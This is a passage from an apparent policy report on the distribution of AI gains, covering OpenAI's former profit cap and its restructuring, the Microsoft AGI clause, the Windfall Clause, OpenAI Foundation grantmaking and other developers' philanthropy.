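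*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, comes closer to measuring benefits across countries. It uses five rounds of Anthropic's data, from January 2025 to February 2026, to estimate how much labour cost AI saves and how the savings are distributed across occupations. This measure values people's time by their wages, so an hour saved for someone who earns $40 an hour counts 20 times as much as one saved for someone who earns $2, even if the second person needs the money more. The saving may also go to the employer or the customer instead of the worker.

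### What a developer could publish each year

A developer that promises to benefit everyone could make that promise easier to check by publishing five statistics. OpenAI could include them in the annual mission report that its agreement with California already requires.

| Annual figure | Already published? |
|---|---|
| Users and messages per working-age person in every country, with refused countries counted as zero | Partly: Anthropic publishes an index and OpenAI a rank |
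| Gini coefficient across countries, and use per person in the countries where the poorest fifth of humanity lives | No |
| Share of use that goes to the developer's strongest model, by country income group | No, although OpenAI has compared reasoning per person |
| Effect on learning, health or income in at least one low-income country, from a study with a comparison group | No |
| Revenue and spending by country | No |

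The first three would take very little work, because the companies already hold the data. Anthropic publishes its country dataset openly, so outsiders can calculate a Gini coefficient for Claude. OpenAI would need to release message counts per person instead of ranks. It might hesitate because competitors could use the figures to find its weakest markets, but it could delay publication by a year or combine the figures for the smallest countries.

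The fourth figure would be the most expensive to obtain and the most informative. A trial could give some schools or clinics an AI service a year before others and compare the results. This would test the claim that AI benefits all of humanity in the kind of country where usage data are scarcest, though one trial wouldn't be enough to prove it.

To commit to improving these figures, a company would need to set a target as well as publish them. The target could be a usage index of at least 0.25 by 2030 in every country it serves, and the company would also need to promise that use per person won't fall anywhere. Haiti's index would have to nearly double for Anthropic to meet that target.

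## Profit caps and the Windfall Clause

Someone who never opens a chatbot could still benefit from AI if its developers gave away part of their profits. OpenAI promised to do this in 2019 by capping what its investors could earn. A year later, researchers at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a similar commitment for every developer. OpenAI gave up its cap in 2025 while still losing money, and no developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

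### How OpenAI's cap worked

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and raised about $130 million in donations, far less than it wanted to spend on computing. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes while the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors, who included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, could receive up to 100 times what they put in.

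According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, early investors and employees were paid first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit received the surplus once they had all reached their profit caps. OpenAI expected that surplus to be by far the largest part, because a company that succeeded in building AGI would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general, quotes Altman as saying in 2020 that OpenAI might capture all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

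The original cap of 100 times the investment cost investors very little, since hardly any investment returns that much. Later investors had different limits, and *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* notes that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It also cites 2023 reports in The Economist and The Information that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a tenfold limit would become 62-fold after ten years and 383-fold after twenty. An investor's return would have to grow by more than 20% a year to catch up with the cap, and few large companies sustain that growth for long.

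Even so, the cap did better on the four-question test than most of the pledges described so far. It specified an act and a trigger, and Altman told Congress in 2023 that it rested on "binding legal commitments". But the parties to those commitments were OpenAI, its nonprofit and its investors, and they could agree to replace the commitments. In its 2025 letter, Not for Private Gain cited reports that investors had made recent funding conditional on removing the cap. If the reports are right, the cap was a real constraint, because investors would not have demanded its removal unless they thought their returns might reach it.

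### Ordinary shares and a warrant

The October 2025 restructuring gave every owner the same ordinary stock, with no limit on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% at closing, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

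The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. Suppose a share cost $100 at closing and the set price is $1,000. If shares trade at $1,500 after 15 years, the Foundation gains $500 on each share the warrant covers.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't calculate what it might bring. The Foundation's tax filing gives a rough idea of the warrant's present value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in stock and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights are probably the warrant.

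OpenAI has since sold new shares, which reduces existing owners' percentage stakes. The table estimates the effect from the size of each funding round. It assumes that the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares and that each valuation includes the new money. The March figures come from Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, and the November figures from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

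| Date | New money | Company's value | Foundation's share | Value of its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | None | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion | 22.0% | $275 billion |

The March estimate fits Not For Private Gain's figure of close to $200 billion in September. The true percentages are probably slightly lower, because OpenAI also pays its staff in shares, including $2.6 billion worth in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

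Dilution hasn't made the Foundation poorer, because OpenAI is now worth much more. But more dilution is coming. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* puts a stock market listing in 2027 at the earliest, and a listing usually involves selling new shares. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, without saying where its own 5% would come from. The Foundation's stake would fall to about 21% if OpenAI issued new shares, or to 17% if the Foundation supplied them all.

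### Which rule pays the nonprofit more

A simplified example shows how differently the two rules work. Suppose investors put in $10 billion with a 100-fold cap, so they can receive at most $1 trillion. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets everything the company pays out above $1 trillion. Under ordinary equity, it gets 26% of the total. If *T* is the total in trillions of dollars, the rules pay equally when:

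**T − 1 = 0.26T, so T = 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35**

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part under 26% equity |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Equity is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI grows to the size of other very large companies, but the cap is much better if OpenAI becomes richer than any company in history. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the other owners would keep $7.4 trillion under equity and $1 trillion under the cap.

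The better choice in advance depends on how likely each total is. If the only possible totals were $500 billion and $10 trillion, the cap would pay more on average if the larger total had more than a 2% chance. OpenAI's leaders presumably thought the chance was higher than that, given what they said AGI would be worth. A charity could still reasonably prefer a fairly safe $130 billion to a small chance of $9 trillion.

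The example may set the break-even point too high. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive at most about $100 billion. Under that cap, the two rules would require equal payments at only $135 billion. Including later investors would raise the break-even point, as would the reported 20% annual increase in the cap.

The example also leaves out taxes, employees and timing. The Foundation can sell shares now, while under the cap it might have waited decades for OpenAI to pay its investors in full. The warrant would narrow the gap at the top of the table, but dilution would widen it. If dilution reduced the Foundation's stake to 22%, it would get $2.2 trillion of the $10 trillion.

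The most important omission is that the choice of rule could change how much money there is to divide. OpenAI says it needed the new structure to raise capital, and it raised $122 billion five months after adopting it. Its main competitors have no profit caps. If OpenAI had kept its caps and fallen behind them, its profits might never have exceeded the limit, and the nonprofit would have received nothing from its claim to profits above it. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the $122 billion investors would have provided on less generous terms.

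The cap and ordinary shares also create different incentives. Under the cap, investors who had reached their limit would have had no financial reason to object if OpenAI cut its prices or gave its products away. With ordinary shares, every owner, including the Foundation, gains from each extra dollar of profit. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents this as an advantage, because a more successful company gives the Foundation more to spend. But the Foundation is also supposed to restrain the company, and owning shares gives it a financial reason not to.

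### The clause that kept AGI from Microsoft

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once limited what technology Microsoft could sell as well as how much money it could make. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license anything. The nonprofit was to govern AGI. Not for Private Gain's 2025 letter suggests that the nonprofit could have subsidized access to AGI or even transferred control of it to a government body.

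The exclusion could work only if someone decided when AGI had arrived. The table follows the account of the terms in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI plans to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion |
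| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it; Microsoft's exclusive rights last until then |
| February 2026 | The companies confirm that the definition and process are unchanged |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to it no longer depend on technological progress |

Under the contract's 2023 definition of AGI, Microsoft would have kept its access until OpenAI had systems capable of earning Microsoft's full return. The Charter's definition doesn't depend on profit, so a system could meet it even if competition kept the system's price close to cost.

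The October 2025 agreement restored independent judgement of whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but gave up most of what the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence had protected. It extended Microsoft's licence for models and products to 2032, including models that OpenAI develops after AGI. If the independent panel had verified AGI, Microsoft would still have lost its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, though that access was to expire in 2030 in any case.

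On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI will keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. AI Magazine puts the cap at US$38bn (*OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*). Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, both conclude that the new terms ended the AGI clause. Any money the cap saves OpenAI belongs to its shareholders, and the Foundation's share is only about 22%.

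Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have turned Brockman's September remark about having reached AGI into a formal claim and asked the panel to verify it. Ending the clause removed bad incentives, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from disputing it. But it also removed one of the few provisions that would have given the arrival of AGI a definite legal consequence.

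### What the Windfall Clause would require

The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAI helped fund the project, and the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, used an OpenAI email address for correspondence.

Under the Windfall Clause, a company would sign a contract promising to donate part of its profits if they became extremely large. The size of the donation would depend on the company's annual profits before income tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that profits count as a windfall at 1% of gross world product, but small donations would start at 0.1%.

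World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. The table applies the report's illustrative schedule to a company that earns $3 trillion a year, or 2.5% of world output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Profits in this bracket | Rate | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
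| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| **Total** | **$3 trillion** | **12% on average** | **$370.8 billion** |

The donation would come to about $45 for every person on Earth. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so the company would always keep more by earning more. Defining the brackets as shares of world output rather than fixed amounts stops economic growth and inflation from pushing ordinary companies over the threshold.

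The other party to the contract would be a distributor, an organization that receives the money and spends it for the common good. The report sketches three possible funds but leaves the main choices open, including whether to divide the money equally between countries, equally between people, or in favour of the poorest.

Directors of an ordinary American company owe duties to shareholders, so it isn't obvious that they may promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts give directors wide discretion over donations and should judge the promise by its expected cost when they make it. A shorter paper with the same title by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) compares the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, then worth about $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Knowingly paying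 him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, but the options were reasonable given the odds.

The 2019 paper also estimates the expected cost of the promise for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If the company reached those earnings, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, the paper puts the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The standard formula gives about $1.1 billion under the same assumptions, but a large technology company could afford either sum.

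This argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If the same payments were ten years away and had a 10% chance of coming due, the promise would have an expected cost of about $200 billion. Directors who could easily have justified signing in 2020 would find it much harder now. OpenAI and Anthropic would have more legal freedom to sign than Alphabet because they are public benefit corporations.

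### How far developers are from the threshold

When O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only company with profits above 0.1% of world output. Apple was at 0.06%. Alphabet has since passed 0.1%, with pre-tax profits of roughly $160 billion in 2025. Most of that profit came from advertising, but the schedule counts all of a company's profits, so Alphabet would owe about $400 million a year. To reach the 1% threshold, it would have to earn more than seven times as much.

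OpenAI is much further away. According to Interfax-Ukraine, it had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Even if all its revenue were profit, it would make about $40 billion a year at that rate, which is a third of the level at which donations start and a thirtieth of the windfall threshold.

The OpenAI Foundation's 22% stake already entitles it to a larger share of profits than the Windfall Clause's schedule would take, and would do so until OpenAI's profits reached about 11% of world output. This comparison slightly overstates the stake's value, because shareholders' claims come after taxes and they receive cash only if the company pays dividends or they sell their shares. The warrant also resembles a variant in the Windfall Clause report, in which a company issues shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value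 pass a set level. Signing the clause would therefore add little to OpenAI's obligations but a great deal to those of Google, Microsoft and Meta, where no charity holds a comparable stake.

According to *FHI Report*, a 2020 summary, O'Keefe's team planned to discuss the idea over the following months with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups. More than six years later, no signatory is publicly known.

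### Whether the clause would hold

A company could try to escape the clause by moving its profits to a sister company that hadn't signed. In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring consolidated accounts and writing the contract to cover every affiliate, but they accept that no drafting can fully stop a company from deliberately breaking its promise.

The report's remedy works better when a company hides its profits than when it doesn't make any. A company that spends all its revenue on data centres can report losses for years while its owners grow rich, as OpenAI's have. Some of the gains from AI will also go to chipmakers, cloud providers and customers that never signed the clause. The report considers measuring market value instead of profit, because a company can't easily understate its market value without upsetting its shareholders. But a company might then owe money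 in a year when it made no profit, as OpenAI would if the threshold were $1 trillion.

Competitors that don't sign are a harder problem. The report answers that the schedule takes almost nothing until a company is extraordinarily successful, and that even the 20% rate is slightly below a typical corporate tax rate. That should protect a company's ability to compete once it is rich. The clause may still make it harder to raise money beforehand, because investors in AI developers are often paying for a small chance of an enormous return. OpenAI's investors reportedly objected to a limit that applied only to such returns.

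*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reaches a more optimistic conclusion using a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI, in which each can go faster by taking less care. Sharing the winner's profits makes winning less valuable, so companies have less reason to neglect safety. When no company is clearly ahead in the model, there is often a version of the clause that leads to full safety and raises every company's expected payoff. Developers would therefore have a selfish reason to sign together, though not necessarily to sign first. They would also have to accept the clause before a leader emerges for the result to hold.

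A signatory might also renegotiate once it had large profits to share. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the contract could be binding and that shareholders would find it difficult to challenge long after signing, but the company and the distributor could still agree to change it. OpenAI's cap ended by agreement when its nonprofit accepted 26% of the shares and a warrant in place of everything above the cap. OpenAI says the board had independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. The nonprofit shared most of its directors with the company, and a distributor that didn't would negotiate harder. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting some or all individuals go to court over how the fund is managed. A similar right to challenge changes to the contract would make a quiet renegotiation much harder.

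Critics of private philanthropy would ask why a fund set up by a company should distribute this money when governments could tax it. The 2019 paper concedes that taxation might be better overall, and would let the contract reduce the donation if taxes and the donation together became too heavy a burden. It gives two arguments for the clause. The first is that the clause needs the consent of a few companies instead of political majorities, which looks weaker now that no company has agreed. The second is that a fund can spend money anywhere, while taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. This argument is much stronger, because nearly all the leading developers pay most of their taxes in the United States, and a pledge to all of humanity also covers the 96% of people who live elsewhere.

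To keep the fund accountable, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest elected decision-makers, a role for international organizations, outside review and a rule that at least two people approve each payment. They would also give companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign, which works against these safeguards. In the example above, the company would help direct $371 billion a year. By comparison, the wealthy governments that report their foreign aid to the OECD gave a total of about $210 billion in 2024.

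## The OpenAI Foundation and other developer philanthropy

The OpenAI Foundation can sell or give away some of its OpenAI shares now, without waiting for a windfall. Its stake makes it the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Its board decides how much to give, how soon and to whom.

### From $7.6 million to $1 billion

OpenAI's nonprofit shrank after it created a for-profit company in 2019. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave $7.6 million in grants. The grants included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for AI safety research, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

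The promises became much larger with the restructuring. In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, its term for preparing society for the risks of AI, but gave no time frame. In March 2026 Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly as a start on the $25 billion. At $1 billion a year, meeting that commitment would take 25 years, or longer if the yearly total also has to cover jobs and community programmes, which aren't part of the commitment.

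News reports often treat these promises as money given. The table separates them from grants and payments.

| Stage | What it means | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term commitment | A promised total with no deadline | $25 billion |
| Spending plan | A sum the Foundation expects to invest by a date | At least $1 billion by March 2027 |
| Approved grants | The Foundation has agreed to fund something | About $41 million in 2025; $1 billion in eight months of 2026 |
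| Payments | Recipients have the money | Several hundred million dollars in the same eight months |

The 2026 figures for approvals and payments come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Another, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, attributes them to the Foundation's tax filing. That seems unlikely because the filing covers 2025, and the Foundation itself is a more plausible source.

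If the figures are right, the Foundation reached $1 billion in approvals almost four months early but may still pay out less than that by the deadline. Taylor's word, "invest", could refer to either approvals or payments. Charities often pay large grants in instalments, so a gap between the two is normal, but patients and schools benefit only when the money is paid.

The Foundation also needed cash. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted by Slashdot, and gave away more than that during the year. The rest must have come from OpenAI, borrowing or selling shares.

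### What the Foundation funds and how it chooses

Taylor announced four programme areas in March, including one on jobs. In August the Foundation expanded its community work into a larger programme for civil society. By October its home page listed three priority programmes, and the jobs programme was not among them.

| Programme | Head | Early priorities | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases | Jacob Trefethen, formerly of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving | Alzheimer's, open health data, diseases that kill many people but attract little funding | $100 million forthcoming in June |
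| AI resilience | Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder | Children's safety, biosecurity, independent testing of models | Over $130 million being finalized in June |
| Jobs and economic impact | Unknown | Labour market research, displaced workers, new ways to share the gains | An initial $250 million |
| Communities and civil society | Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president | Local nonprofits, health care, city services | $200 million, plus part of a $50 million partnership |

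The June figures come from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and the jobs figure comes from CNA's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. Two of the three known heads came from OpenAI, which gives them useful technical knowledge but makes the Foundation less of an outsider.

The People-First AI Fund, which supports local nonprofits, has the clearest selection process. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), nearly 3,000 organizations answered its first open call, and 208 of them, or about 7%, shared $40.5 million. The average grant was about $195,000. The Foundation's board directed a further $9.5 million itself, as planned in the announcement quoted in Larks's *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants* (2025). A new open call in summer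 2026 led to $50 million for 163 organizations.

These grants are unrestricted, so a legal aid office can spend one on salaries or rent. They are also "product-agnostic", meaning recipients can use any company's AI or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Both conditions are good evidence that the fund isn't a disguised discount on ChatGPT. OpenAI could still gain customers, because the fund encourages nonprofits to try AI and ChatGPT is the best-known product.

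For its larger grants, the Foundation seems mostly to approach partners itself. Taylor planned to work with leading research institutions on Alzheimer's and to hold a workshop for disease experts and AI researchers. The jobs programme will run some projects directly. In July 2026 the Foundation was approving hundreds of millions of dollars in grants while, according to its job advertisement *Head of Grant Operations*, it was still recruiting someone to design its procedures for vetting and monitoring them.

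### How much reaches other countries

All 208 organizations in the first round were in the United States. The table adds the other grants whose recipients and amounts are known.

| Grants | Recipients | Total | Recipients abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first open call | 208 American nonprofits | $40.5 million | $0 |
| People-First AI Fund, board-directed | Six American health and journalism organizations | $9.5 million | $0 |
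| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. | $50 million | $0 |
| Common Health Coalition | An American network of health organizations | $100 million | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$200 million** | **0%** |

The true foreign share is probably higher than zero. In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to improve city services, and its open call accepts cities anywhere in the world. If the OpenAI Foundation paid the whole sum and all of it went abroad, the foreign share would rise to 20%. The OpenAI Foundation also has a project on forecasts for smallholder farmers, most of whom live in poor countries. The table also omits about $840 million of the $1 billion approved in 2026.

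Some American recipients can also help people in other countries. Every Cure, which uses AI to look for new uses for existing drugs, could find a treatment that doctors in Nairobi prescribe. Dollar For helps Americans get their hospital bills forgiven, so its work can't benefit people abroad in a similar way.

The largest grant in the table has the unusually clear goal of doubling hepatitis C cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts, with more regions to follow (Makanju, *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*). Effective drugs have existed for over a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. AI tools would search medical records for patients who have dropped out of care, so that staff can contact them.

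Outsiders will be able to check whether cure rates double, while most of OpenAI's national partnerships offer no comparable check. But a donor trying to cure as many people as possible would probably start in low- and middle-income countries. Most of the about 50 million people with chronic hepatitis C live there, and since 2023 some of these countries have been able to buy tests and a full course of drugs for under $80 a person. At that price, $100 million would buy tests and drugs for 1.25 million people. Finding patients and paying nurses would cost extra, so the real number would be lower, but it could still be far higher than four American states can achieve.

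The Foundation's legal position gives it little reason to spend money abroad. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of the California agreement, the nonprofit holds charitable assets in the state for the benefit of Californians. Its mission is still to benefit all of humanity, but the officials who supervise it represent two American states and are unlikely to object that too much of the money stays in the country.

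### The 5% comparison

Not For Private Gain calls the Foundation's pace slow and compares it with the rule for private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one family or company. They must generally spend about 5% of their investment assets on charity each year or face an excise tax, as JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) explains. The table applies that rate to the previous section's estimate of the value of the Foundation's stake in November.

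| Date | Value of the stake | $1 billion as a share | 5% of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $130 billion | 0.8% | $6.5 billion |
| September 2026 | About $200 billion | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| November 2026 | $275 billion | 0.4% | $13.8 billion |

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so it has no required minimum payout. If it became a private foundation, it would probably also have to sell part of its stake, because a private foundation and its insiders together generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

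Even a private foundation wouldn't be in breach yet, because it has until the end of the following year to spend the required amount. The $10 billion for 2026 would be due by the end of 2027.

The Foundation's wealth is also hard to spend. OpenAI shares don't trade on a stock exchange, and the $275 billion estimate is based on what investors paid for a small number of new shares in November. A seller offering billions of dollars' worth might have to accept less. Still, there are buyers for large amounts. OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion in shares in October 2025, and the company sold $15 billion of new ones in November 2026. A private foundation would have to value hard-to-sell stock and include it in the calculation anyway.

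The Foundation could sell its ordinary shares without losing control of OpenAI, because its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of stock. It could also give ordinary shares directly to other charities and let them decide when to sell.

A better argument for going slowly is that the Foundation isn't ready. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, while the Gates Foundation needs more than 2,000 staff to give away about $9 billion a year. Another is that waiting has been profitable so far. If the Foundation had sold $10 billion of shares in October 2025, it would have given up stock worth about $21 billion by November 2026. But that gain is clear only in hindsight, and a charity with nearly all its wealth in one company could lose it just as quickly.

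Waiting to spend also conflicts with what OpenAI says about AI. If AGI is close, money for biosecurity or displaced workers is worth more now than in ten years. When the Foundation announced its jobs programme, it said that the window to get this right "is shorter than we're used to". A charity that believed this would probably accept some waste in order to spend faster.

A 5% rule wouldn't ensure that the money did much good, though. The Musk Foundation, a private foundation run by xAI's founder, gave away almost $400 million in 2025, or 2.5% of its roughly $16 billion. More than three-quarters of that went to another nonprofit that Elon Musk had set up, to run schools near Austin, Texas. JawaPos notes that one low year doesn't prove a violation, since the Musk Foundation can make up the shortfall later.

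### Whether the Foundation pays OpenAI's bills

In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a national nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft were also founding partners, but they appeared to contribute from their for-profit businesses, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain. The coalition argues that if the OpenAI company could and would have paid instead, the Foundation's contribution wastes money meant for charity.

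If a founding partner contributes $10 million and the OpenAI company pays, the company's owners bear the cost in proportion to their shares. Ignoring tax, the Foundation bears about $2.2 million and the other owners about $7.8 million. If the Foundation pays instead, it bears the whole $10 million and the other owners save their $7.8 million, while OpenAI gets much the same goodwill.

The criticism depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done, which nobody outside the company knows. RAISE US fits the Foundation's jobs programme well, and the Foundation could reasonably answer that it would have funded the same work even if OpenAI's competitors had never joined. But three of those competitors paid from company funds, which suggests that a technology company would see this as an ordinary business expense. The Foundation could settle the matter for future grants by publishing a rule on which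 costs the company should pay.

### Anthropic, Google and Musk

No charity owns a comparable stake in Anthropic, so most giving connected with it depends on individuals. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match them. He did not set a deadline or name any causes.

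Anthropic's early job advertisements offered to match employees' donations of equity three to one, up to half of their equity grant. An employee with a grant worth $1 million could donate $500,000 and have Anthropic add $1.5 million, so charities would receive $2 million. Later advertisements offered only a one-to-one match, on up to a quarter of the grant.

How firmly this money is committed depends on who controls it. A founder who still owns the shares can change his mind. Once he puts them into a donor-advised fund, an account run by a charity, the charity legally controls them and he can only recommend where they go. He gets a tax deduction at once, but the shares can stay in the fund for years.

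Anthropic's corporate programmes are smaller. Its Economic Futures Program funds research on how AI affects work. The research could inform policy in many countries, but the programme pays researchers rather than people who lose their jobs.

Google.org is Google's philanthropic arm. When Google went public in 2004, its founders wrote that they intended to devote about 1% of the company's equity and profits to philanthropy "in some form". One percent of Alphabet's pre-tax profits in 2025 was about $1.6 billion. The founders' letter isn't a contract with any charity, and Google can count staff time as well as cash.

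Google.org's AI grants have been modest but international. In 2019 it divided $25 million among 20 organizations in 12 countries, chosen from 2,602 applications. In 2025 Google announced $37 million for AI in Africa, including $25 million for work on food security and the $3 million for Masakhane's language research.

| Source of money | Who controls it | What is legally committed | Where it goes |
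|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | A board that mostly overlaps with OpenAI's | All its assets must serve its charitable mission; no minimum payout | The United States, in the grants that can be traced |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Each donor | Only what they have already transferred | Largely unknown |
| Google.org | Google | Individual grants | Many countries, including in Africa |
| Musk Foundation | Musk and two other directors | About 5% of assets a year | Mostly a Texas school project |

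The OpenAI Foundation has by far the strongest legal commitment, because its directors can't keep its assets or give them to investors. But the law leaves decisions about how fast and where to spend the money almost entirely to the board. Google.org has the weaker pledge but has been more willing to spend outside its own country, so a mission that names all of humanity evidently isn't what leads a donor to give abroad.

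OpenAI's pledge probably affected how much the Foundation has, because the attorneys general intervened to protect its charitable assets. Scrutiny affected the timing of the giving more than the pledge did. OpenAI revived its nearly dormant nonprofit in 2025, while negotiating with those officials, and set up the first $50 million fund that September, a month before the deal closed.

### Grants and the product

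Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people tend to focus on whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose. He considers it equally important to ask whether the product itself serves humanity (WTOP News).

Grants can reduce some of the product's inequalities. Paying Amharic or Wolof speakers to create open recordings and text would help every developer train a better model. $1 billion is more than 300 times what Google gave Masakhane. The voice technology project that the Foundation announced in September 2026 might do some of this work. Its grants for testing models with children could also expose faults that OpenAI would find hard to ignore.

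High prices are harder for a charity to address. At India's price of ₹399 a month, $1 billion would buy a year of ChatGPT Go for about 19 million people, but the money would go to OpenAI and therefore mostly to shareholders other than the Foundation. Grants also can't give a doctor in Cuba access to ChatGPT, because OpenAI refuses to provide it there.

None of the grants described here required OpenAI to change its prices, the languages it supports or the countries it serves. The Foundation could press for such changes without spending anything, since it appoints the company's directors. If OpenAI cut its prices in poor countries by a total of $1 billion a year, the Foundation would bear only about $220 million of the lost profit. On that measure, providing $1 billion in benefits through a price cut would cost the Foundation much less than providing it through a grant.

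The effect on the Foundation's wealth could be much larger. In November 2026 investors valued OpenAI at about 31 times its annual revenue. If they applied the same multiple to the lost $1 billion, the company's value would fall by $31 billion and the Foundation's stake by almost $7 billion. The fall might be smaller if lower prices brought in enough new customers. But a board that judged its success by the size of its endowment would prefer making the grant to cutting the price.

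## Proposals to give every person a share of AI

The OpenAI Foundation's board chooses who gets its grants. Some proposals would instead give everyone a share of AI, or of the wealth it creates, without requiring them to apply. Altman has suggested several, starting before ChatGPT existed, and similar ideas reached Congress and the White House in 2026.

### What people could receive

A scheme could share out computing capacity, ownership of companies, or money. Some proposals combine them, for example through a public fund that owns shares and pays out cash.

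| What is shared | How it would reach a person | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, measured in tokens | A balance to use, sell or give away | Developers, who lose sales, or taxpayers, if a government buys the tokens |
| Company shares | Shares in a personal account, or in a fund that holds them for everyone | Existing shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company |
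| Cash | A bank transfer or mobile payment | Taxpayers, or shareholders if the money comes from a fund that was given shares |

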